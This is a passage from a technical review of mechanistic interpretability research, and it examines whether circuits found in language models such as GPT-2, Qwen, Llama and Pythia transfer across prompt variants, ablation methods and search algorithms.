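The transferred circuits still scored between 39% and 96% in these seven pairs. The worst was Qwen's circuit for the third item, which scored 39% on questions about the eighth item, compared with 93% for the eighth item's own circuit. One of the milder failures was Llama's three-name circuit, which scored 91% on prompts with the extra sentence, compared with 98% for those prompts' own circuit. That gap of 6.4 points counts as a failure because it exceeds the pair's noise floor of 4.7 points. A reader who wanted to know whether the circuit was still useful would probably count 91% as a success.

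The criterion is lenient in other cases, because a transfer fails only if the circuit scores too low. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, producing almost twice the full model's response. The transfer still counts as successful because the two-item circuit scored only 1.11, but 1.98 is a poor match if the aim is to reproduce what the model does.

The noise floor also accounts only for variation in the test prompts, not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Rai and colleagues report that circuits found on separate halves of the same variant have a Jaccard index of 0.58 (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either). Two random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.03. A second search on the same variant would therefore find a noticeably different circuit, which might get a different score. This could explain some of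 the smaller failures, and running the same test on a variant's second circuit would show whether it does.

Overlap is a weak guide to transfer. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. The last two figures are not far below the 0.58 for two halves of one variant.

Most of the pairs transferred in one direction only. Qwen's circuit for the first item in a list of eight scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93. In the other direction, the eighth item's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first, where the first item's own circuit scored 0.80. (The paper's text gives this last score as 0.93, but its full results list 0.80.) To explain such asymmetries, Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other,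 or that the two may be different but partly overlap. The search may also have found a better circuit on one variant than on the other.

Circuits changed gradually with position. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth overlapped by 0.41, and transfer also weakened with distance. Someone who had tested only positions 1 and 8 could therefore make a reasonable guess about position 7 from the result for 8. The transport formula does not include such guesses, because it treats every untested type as completely unknown. Guessing from neighbours requires the extra assumption that effects change smoothly, which seems fair for positions in a list but has no obvious meaning for a change from active to passive.

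### Variants of the indirect-object prompt

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven indirect-object pairs transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues found a circuit on ordinary prompts with two names, and it scored 0.73 on its own test set. The table below gives its scores.

| Variant | Example or change | Model's accuracy | Score of the two-name circuit | Score of the variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
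| Subject first | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave..." | 99.6% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object first | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave..." | 98.8% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Passive | "...John was given a drink by" | 94.8% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Extra sentence | "...Mary was talking on the phone. John gave a drink to" | 68.4% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Three names | "...John and Mary gave a drink to" (answer: Sam) | 60.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
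| Letter labels | "...Person X gave a drink to Person" | 99.8% | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The two-name prompts are a mixture of the first two rows. Their circuit scored 0.76 on prompts that put the subject first and 0.40 on prompts that put the indirect object first. With equal weighting, the combined score would be about 0.58, so the reported 0.73 must weight subject-first prompts much more heavily, either because the test set had more of them or because the model responds to them more strongly. Someone who saw only the combined score would overestimate how well the circuit works on prompts that put the indirect object first.

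The last column shows that the search doesn't always find the best circuit for a variant. On passive prompts, the passive circuit scored 0.52, while the subject-first circuit scored 0.85. If a variant's own circuit is this poor, other circuits can easily match it, so a successful transfer to that variant is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The opposite transfer fails, since the passive circuit scored 0.72 on subject-first prompts and the subject-first circuit scored 0.85. But this may only mean that the search did badly on passive prompts.

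The letter labels are more convincing, because the model is almost perfect on both versions and each circuit does clearly better on its own prompts. But they change more than the vocabulary. The prompt ends with "Person", so the model has to produce a letter that follows a title, which may explain some of the difference between the circuits.

An earlier study of the same model was more favourable. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) took the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and tested it on prompts that repeat the indirect object. The published algorithm drops any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names are repeated. But Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit generalised surprisingly well. The model reused all the circuit's components and only added some input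 connections. They attribute the circuit's success on these prompts to a mechanism missing from the original account, which they call "S2 hacking" after the second mention of the subject.

The extra-sentence variant also repeats the indirect object. On that variant, Rai and colleagues' results agree with Nainani and colleagues', since the two-name circuit performed slightly better than the circuit found for the variant itself. The less favourable results come from other changes to the prompt and from a stricter test. Nainani and colleagues tested whether the original components still performed the task, while Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit made of individual edges performed it as well as one found specifically for the new prompts.

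Their result also shows that a circuit can generalise to new prompts even when the explanation of it does not. The same heads worked on the new prompts, but "drop the repeated name" did not explain why. A researcher who had checked only the faithfulness score would have missed this.

### One circuit for two tasks

Testing on a wide mixture of prompts might seem to solve the problem, but Rai and colleagues show that a single circuit can do well on a mixture without there being a single mechanism. They pooled equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks, searched for one circuit, and tested it on each task separately. These are their results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

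| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits were each useless on the other task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks did well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. Across all the tasks, models and search methods tested, between 88% and 99% of a mixed circuit's edges belonged to at least one of the two separate circuits.

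The mixture of prompts used to find a circuit doesn't have to be balanced. Rai and colleagues combined indirect-object prompts with sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small. When indirect-object prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit found on the mixture recovered 88% of the indirect-object circuit's score. At 40%, it recovered the full score.

The effect is common but not universal. With EAP, a cruder search method, two of the nine mixtures didn't show it. In one of these, Llama's circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for only one of the tasks. Rai and colleagues claim only that mechanisms can be mixed without affecting the faithfulness score.

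A circuit that scores high on 15 pooled templates may contain one mechanism that works on all of them or several that each work on only some. A shared mechanism might well extend to a sixteenth template, but if the mechanisms are separate, there is no reason to expect any of them to apply.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They calculate how much each edge matters for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and look for a circuit in each cluster. The types $z$ in the transport formula can then be based on the model's behaviour rather than on the researcher's idea of what makes prompts alike.

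The method worked well when the differences were large. It separated prompts from different tasks without being given the labels. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, between 87% and 100% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. In four of the seven, the clusters' circuits each clearly covered a different variant, but circuits from random groups of prompts did the same in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Within a task, Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which a researcher with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know.

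### Why circuits vary from sample to sample

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three reasons why repeated tests of a circuit give different results. The search may find a different circuit on a new batch of similar prompts (resampling variance) or on reworded prompts (rephrasing variance). The same circuit may also score very differently from one prompt to another (sample-wise variance).

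They trace some of the resampling variance to how EAP-IG scores edges. The method moves the input from the paired prompt to the clean one in small steps, then multiplies the total change in each activation by the output's average sensitivity to that activation. The resulting score can be misleading if the activation changes most where the output is insensitive to it.

Their counterexample has two components. Over three steps, the first one's activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and each unit of movement changes the output by 1, 0 and 1. Its real contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, but EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average sensitivity of 2/3 and gets 10/9. The second component moves by 1 in each step with a constant sensitivity of 1/3, so it contributes 1 and EAP-IG scores it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first component above the second, although it contributes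 less. (The paper prints both scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies movement by sensitivity within each step, then adds up the products. They tested it on four models by drawing four batches of 1,000 prompts from the same source and comparing the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across batches at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, so the method mainly makes it easier to tell a real difference between prompts from noise in the search.

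Even with better scoring, circuits still vary when a prompt is rephrased. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject–verb agreement, where the model should give a singular noun a singular verb and a plural noun a plural one. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in a second small model.

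They conclude from this that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because there are endless ways to phrase the task and each could involve a different circuit. The evidence for different circuits is good, but it doesn't require that conclusion. Endless phrasings could still fall into a few types, with the phrasings in each type sharing a circuit. The two large groups in the agreement data fit this better than one circuit per phrasing. Rai and colleagues' results on sequence completion, where all nine pairs transferred both ways, also suggest that a circuit sometimes covers several versions of a task.

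Wu and colleagues illustrate the danger with two prompts whose circuits have an overlap of only 0.126:

| | Prompt 93 | Prompt 858 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
| Paired prompt | "The senator likes to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parents" |
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
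| Other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

Each number is the probability of a verb that agrees with the subject minus the probability of one that doesn't. The prompts test subject–verb agreement, as described in the paper's text. The task is mislabeled as indirect object identification in the paper's table caption, since the prompts contain no names and the answer is a verb.

The circuit from prompt 858 works fairly well on prompt 93. When the circuit from prompt 93 is run on prompt 858, the model ends up preferring the wrong kind of verb, with a score of −0.224. Wu and colleagues say that this circuit pushes the output in the opposite direction from the one intended, but the table doesn't establish that. Every edge outside the circuit carries values from the paired prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit that did nothing would leave the model with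 that prompt's output, and the score would presumably be negative. Without the paired prompt's score for comparison, we can't rule out that −0.224 only means the circuit failed to move the output. The transfer fails either way, but a circuit that has no effect is much less worrying to someone who wants to steer a model than one that does the reverse of what they intend.

These prompts also differ in more than phrasing. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word. In the sentence about senators, the model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural across several words. People would call both subject–verb agreement, but it isn't surprising if a network needs different connections for them.

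Wu and colleagues tested whether models trained to have very few nonzero weights use the same circuit for every template. Such models tend to have smaller circuits, and the ones tested had been trained by other researchers. Wu and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had a similar test loss, on two tasks about Python code. The average overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one on the first task, and 0.39 in both on the second. Making the sparse models sparser increased the overlap between templates, but it also increased the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may just have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

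### Extreme scores on individual prompts

Sample-wise variance is the least alarming of the three. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's "unfaithfulness" on a prompt as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is how much the output changes between the paired prompt and the clean one. A perfect circuit has $U = 0$. On one agreement template, most prompts had low values but one reached 20, even though Wu and colleagues had found a separate circuit for each prompt.

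The cause is usually a small change in the full model's output, which is the denominator of $U$. Suppose the output changes by 0.5 in the full model and by 0.3 in the circuit. The gap is 0.2 and $U$ is 0.4. If the output instead changes by 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 in the circuit, the gap is still 0.2, but $U$ is 20. Wu and colleagues found that the highest values of $U$ occurred where the model's response was close to zero, while the gap tended to be larger where the response was strong.

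They recommend adding up the responses over all prompts before taking the ratio, as in the 76% example above, because a few prompts with tiny responses can dominate an average of the individual ratios. This makes sense for judging how much of the total behaviour a circuit accounts for. But the total can hide a template on which the model responds weakly and the circuit misses most of the response, so it is safer to report the ratio for each template as well.

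The small denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that when the model responds more strongly, the most important edges contribute much more and the rest only a little more, which they call selective contribution scaling. On a prompt with a weak response, the unimportant edges therefore make up a larger share of the total, and a circuit of fixed size leaves out more of that total. A circuit found on prompts with a strong response will therefore probably be less complete on prompts with a weak one, even if the model handles both in the same way.

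### Stable circuits and correct answers

Sun (2025) argues in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that a model that uses different circuits for different versions of a task often does the task less well. Sun scores every edge by how much the model's performance changes when that edge is ablated, which avoids choosing a cut-off for which edges count as part of the circuit. Two versions of a task have similar circuits if the edges rank in a similar order on both, and a model's circuit is stable if the average rank correlation between versions is high.

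The main test was addition in Gemma 2 2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five families: both numbers the same length, lengths differing by one, the first number longer, the second number longer, and a one-digit second number. A model that had learned that $a + b = b + a$ should not need to treat a long first number differently from a long second one. Accuracy also depended on the order, in some cases differing by more than 20% between a subtask and the one with the lengths swapped. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

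This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. Sun's edge scores measure changes in performance, so they depend on how well the model does before ablation. If the model is mostly guessing on some subtask, ablating an edge can't lower its performance much further, and the ranking of edges there will be partly noise. The model's failure could therefore make the circuit look unstable.

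Finding different circuits for two versions of a task is a bad sign only if both versions should have the same solution. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. If the only operator is "not", brackets don't change the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding brackets lowered its performance by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, since "(not True) and False" is false while "not (True and False)" is true. The circuits differed here too, but the model's performance was much less affected.

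In a third experiment, asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step about statements on sport improved their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. Sun divided these statements at random, so the experiment tested stability only across random samples, not across new kinds of statement. Sun calls this evidence preliminary and acknowledges that the whole study covers few tasks and models.

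A model can evidently use somewhat different circuits on two versions of a task and be right on both. On the indirect-object task, Llama's accuracy was 100% on all six variants that Rai and colleagues checked, including the one with names and the one with letter labels, but the circuit found on each of those two did not transfer fully to the other.

### Telling a failed circuit from a failed model

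A low score on new prompts can have three causes. The circuit may have been incomplete in a way that didn't show up on the original prompts. The model may use a different circuit for the new prompts. Or the model may be unable to do the task on those prompts, so there is no successful behaviour for a circuit to explain.

Testing a circuit starts with measuring the full model's accuracy on the task. Rai and colleagues excluded GPT-2 small from addition, where its accuracy was 0%, and from entity binding, where it ranged from 10.6% to 54.6%. Low accuracy can also come from a flaw in the test. They excluded Qwen too, which scored 28.6% on simple addition, but they note that its tokenizer splits most of the numbers into pieces, so the "right answer" in their test was only a fragment of a number.

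Results are harder to interpret on prompts near the limit of a model's ability. Qwen got 57.0% right on a version of entity binding with two coloured boxes. The full model's score was almost the same as the score with every edge set from the paired prompt, so the denominator of the faithfulness ratio was close to zero and the noise floor was about 122 percentage points. Rai and colleagues left out the pair that used this variant. A circuit can still transfer where the model struggles. GPT-2 small was right only 68.4% of the time on prompts with an extra sentence, but the two-name circuit accounted for as much of the model's response as the variant's own circuit did.

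If the model does well on the new prompts but the old circuit doesn't, the next step is to search for a circuit on the new prompts. A circuit that works better there might be a different mechanism or an improved version of the old one. To help tell which, the researcher can ablate the old circuit on the new prompts. This should do little harm if the model doesn't use it there, although self-repair can produce the same result. The researcher can also add to the old circuit the edges it lacks from the new one, then test it on the original prompts. If it improves there too, the old circuit was incomplete from the start.

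| Full model on the new prompts | Old circuit on the new prompts | Further test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well | Does well | Check that the proposed algorithm also predicts the results | The circuit transfers, though the account of how it works may not |
| Does well | Does badly | Adding the missing edges also improves the circuit on the original prompts | The original circuit was incomplete |
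| Does well | Does badly | Ablating the old circuit does little harm, and a new circuit works | The model uses a different circuit |
| Does badly | Any score | Check the tokens and the scoring, then study the errors separately | The model itself fails |

Real cases often fall between these rows. Llama does well on both the names and the letter labels, each circuit recovers 78% or 79% of the response on the other's prompts, and the overlap is 0.38. The model probably uses some of the same parts for both versions and some different ones. A single verdict on whether the circuit "generalises" would omit this partial sharing. Reporting the two scores and the model's accuracy on each version would let readers apply the transport formula to their own mixture of prompts.

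## How the choice of method changes the verdict on generalisation

Two researchers can test the same network on the same prompts and still disagree about whether a circuit generalises. They may have compared circuits in different ways, replaced activations with different values, or expected the circuit to reproduce different behaviour. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only one of these choices.

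### Comparing circuits by their edges or by their performance

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompt were. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The rule is the same for all words, so a model shouldn't need a separate mechanism for rare ones.

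They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth set mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples from each set for each model, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and keeps each removal only if it changes the model's output by less than a threshold.

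The circuits seem to specialise when compared by their edges. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands. The gap was small in all five models, but its 95% interval excluded zero in each. Only 27% of the edges in the largest model's circuits appeared for all five sets of prompts, compared with 74% in the smallest model. A researcher might conclude from this evidence alone that larger models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

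The circuits are nearly interchangeable when judged by performance. The largest model's circuits gave the right word on 88% of new prompts from their own set and 86% of prompts from the other sets. The difference was two or three percentage points in the other models too. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialisation".

Circuits transferred better in one direction than the other, which the averages do not show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts from the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were right on only 71.7% of prompts from the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Rai and colleagues, who judge each direction separately, might well have counted this as one-way transfer.

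Another of the study's tests probably adds no new evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of edges common to all five sets, added the edges "specific" to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others, so they concluded that these edges do nothing special for their own band. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, to two decimal places. Elsewhere, the paper reports that edges found for only one set add almost nothing. The added edges were therefore probably all the edges outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four sets, which would be expected to help on several bands. If so, the test only repeats the comparison of 88% with 86%.

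In the largest model, the core alone gave the right word on only about 12% of prompts. The lenient rule for keeping edges, described earlier, raised this circuit's apparent accuracy by 85 percentage points. The result also depends on the definition of "common". Including edges found for at least three of the five sets, rather than only those found for all five, recovered at least 99% of the core's missing accuracy in the four larger models.

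Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied last-token activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. These figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in one case), so the activations may already have contained the answer. The swap shows that the models represent the answer in much the same way for rare and common words, but they could still compute it differently.

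To test whether these methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. The first token indicated whether to copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a table memorised in training. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired only the copying, and ablating the MLPs there impaired only the recall. In these six, the circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21, and edges from one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule. The methods can therefore detect two mechanisms that rely on different kinds of component, although they might miss a subtler difference.

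The results for subject–verb agreement were similar to those for copying. On the three bands with matched word lengths, the circuits' advantage on their own band was at most 1.9 percentage points, and it was statistically significant in only one of the five models.

### Changing the ablation on the same circuits

On the copying task, circuits had a small advantage on their own band, which was significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspected that resample ablation had caused this advantage, so they tested the same circuits with two other replacements. The table gives the gains in accuracy over the common core, first on the circuit's own band and then on the other bands.

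| Pythia model | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
| 160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| 410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| 1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it almost vanished under zero ablation. The researchers conclude that it was an artefact of resampling, but the results don't support this well. Zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so an advantage could hardly have appeared. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger than under resampling (0.068 against 0.016 in the 410M model, for example), but it varied too much to be significant.

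A result that is significant with one ablation but not with another doesn't show that the two ablations differ in their effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues make this point about subject–verb agreement. They compared the ablations directly and found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On the copying task, the safer conclusion is that any advantage is small under resampling and uncertain under the other two ablations.

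### Whole components, neurons and features

Li and Subramani changed the size of the parts that make up a circuit. They tested whether the same parts matter from one example of a task to the next, which is the narrowest kind of generalisation. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

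They measured consistency by reuse, the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure necessity, they ablated the circuit and, separately, a random set of the same size and type. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses with the circuit ablated than with the random set ablated, as a fraction of its original accuracy. They searched for circuits with EAP-IG and with RelP, a related method that calculates the output's sensitivity to each activation differently. The table shows median reuse and mean necessity over tasks and models.

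| Parts and search method | Reuse | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With the same networks, prompts and search method, reuse is 88.6% for whole components and 3.9% for neurons. A researcher who looked at components could conclude that a model does a task in much the same way every time, while one who looked at neurons could conclude almost the opposite.

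Neither conclusion is well supported. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is 24 components, and on addition an average of 23.7 of those were MLPs. If nearly every MLP is in every prompt's circuit, reuse has to be high, so we learn little from it about addition in particular. Low reuse of neurons is also weak evidence of different mechanisms, since different parts can do the same job, as in the copying circuits.

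Average reuse under EAP-IG also depends on the cut-off, falling to 38.5% if a component has to appear in every prompt's circuit rather than in half of them.

Zero and mean ablation gave much the same results, and the accuracy losses they caused had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of whole components. The search method mattered much more, since necessity was 0.56 for EAP-IG's component circuits and 0.11 for RelP's. In this study, changing the search method also altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

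### Successes and errors

Most tests of a circuit use prompts that the model nearly always gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. They separated the prompts the full model got right from those it got wrong, then measured how often the circuit's answer matched the model's in each group. When the model was wrong, only the same wrong answer counted as a match.

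On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit and three circuits found by automated methods agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. All three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution, rather than selecting only for right answers.

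In a second task, a four-layer network predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates. It was right on 65% of the prompts. The table shows the circuits' agreement with the network, first on the prompts the network got right and then on those it got wrong.

| Task and circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
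| Indirect object, found by hand | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% | 100% / 10.0% |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% | 99.8% / 44.0% |
| Python, found by hand | 77.1% / 35.8% | 47.2% / 38.9% | 81.6% / 42.5% |
| Python, EAP-IG | 65.6% / 69.4% | 66.3% / 66.3% | 89.9% / 60.0% |

In the last row, the network, the prompts and the circuit stay the same, and only the replacement values change. The circuit reproduces errors slightly better than successes under mean ablation, but successes much better than errors under optimal ablation. Whether this circuit "explains errors as well as successes" therefore depends on which ablation is used.

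A higher score on errors isn't always an improvement. Resampling raised the hand-found indirect-object circuit's agreement with the model on the prompts the model got wrong from 15.2% to 40.6%, but largely because the circuit made so many errors of its own. It also made the circuit disagree with the model on 8.8% of the prompts the model got right. Over 100,000 prompts, the circuit would choose the wrong name about 9,100 times, ten times as often as the model, and the model would also be wrong on only about 360 of those prompts.

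Models also tend to make errors when two answers have similar scores, and even a slightly inaccurate circuit could then pick the other answer. To test whether this explains the gap, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer the model had chosen by a similarly narrow margin. For the hand-found indirect-object circuit under mean ablation, agreement was still 94.9% on the right answers and 14.8% on the errors, so narrow margins explain little of the gap.

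Margins matter more on multiple-choice science questions. One circuit in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all questions the model got right, but on only 46.7% of those with narrow margins. It agreed on 54.9% of the questions the model got wrong. The circuit matches the model poorly on close decisions in general, and it does no worse on errors than on correct answers with narrow margins.

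The scarcity of errors among the search prompts may only partly explain why the circuits reproduce errors poorly. On the harder science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the search prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.3% of the model's successes and only 54.4% of its errors. Giving errors half the total weight in an indirect-object search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on successes from 98.7% to 91.0%.

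Zhang and colleagues had more success restoring parts that Wang and colleagues' circuit leaves out. They made 63 additions, each of a head at a particular token position, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the 225 prompts the model got wrong, and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on those it got right. Random additions with a matching structure reached 17% to 41% on the model's errors. Shifting the output towards the repeated name reached 20%, with about the same loss of agreement on the model's successes, so the additions did more than make the circuit err more often.

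Many of these errors depended on the object being given. In one example, the full model wrongly continues "Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read from "snack", and left the rest of the circuit's run on the original prompt. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the additions had reproduced an error. The published account of the circuit is about names and their positions, so a reader would not expect the object to matter. Mean ablation hides the object's influence because it averages over different objects.

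The gap matters most when a claim is applied to prompts where the model errs more often. On the original mixture, the hand-found circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts under mean ablation, because errors are rare. When Wang and colleagues mentioned the indirect object a second time, the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts. If agreement stayed the same both on prompts the model gets right and on prompts it gets wrong, overall agreement would fall to about 80%. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the extra mention may cause errors of a different kind.

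### Predicting failures on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can carry over features, as well as circuits, to new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a model's internal values whether its answer would be right, on tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and following instructions. They compared features that play a causal role in the model's behaviour with features chosen without regard to cause.

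They propose two methods. The first, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the network realises the key variables of a causal account on the new input. For the earlier sum of three numbers, it would check whether the activations that should hold the sum of the first two act as that sum. The second, value probing, reads the values of those variables and uses them to predict whether the answer is right.

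Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Both methods scored high on familiar kinds of input and outperformed predictions based on non-causal features on unfamiliar kinds.

The film reviews and restaurant complaints from earlier suggest why this might happen. A probe trained on those texts could rely on topic, but if the model uses only sentiment, changing the topic direction would not change its output, even on the original texts. An intervention can therefore rule out a feature that looks useful in the training data. This is a reason to expect causal features to hold up better on new inputs, though the model may use a different feature there. Value probing also remains evidence of association on each new input, because the causal evidence comes from the earlier step in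 which the researcher decides which variables to read.

Probes for truth do not always generalise. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes could fail on something as simple as the negation of a statement. Even when probes generalise equally well, their directions can differ in how much they influence the model's output. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared several kinds of probe. One of the simplest, which takes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, generalised to other datasets about as well as the alternatives, but its direction had more influence on the model's output.

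Steering vectors can fail to generalise even though they are interventions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors often worked on new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts they were brittle to reasonable changes in the wording. Their effect also varied greatly between inputs of the same kind, which an average would hide. These studies used different models, tasks and scores from those Huang and colleagues used, so they can't show whether probes, steering vectors or causal variables generalise best.

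### Explanations of a single prompt

Some researchers explain one prompt at a time and make no claim about a whole task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known example, Anthropic's attribution graphs. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, the graph shows how these features affect one another and the output.

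The replacement model uses the attention patterns from the original model's run on a prompt, and adds an error term for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. This guarantees that the two models produce the same output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Another prompt has different attention patterns and errors, so it needs a new graph.

The evidence for a graph comes from interventions on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step on this prompt, but it doesn't show how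 often the model answers such questions that way, since the model might have memorised some of the answers.

The researchers also looked for some of their features on other prompts. One feature that helps to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume. This check can show that one feature recurs in a similar role, but the rest of the graph may not apply to the other prompts.

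Li and Subramani give an idea of how much a set of features changes between prompts, although they used sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B rather than the replacement model behind attribution graphs. Average reuse across their six tasks was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Much of the difference comes from the addition task, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

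In the most striking case, the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

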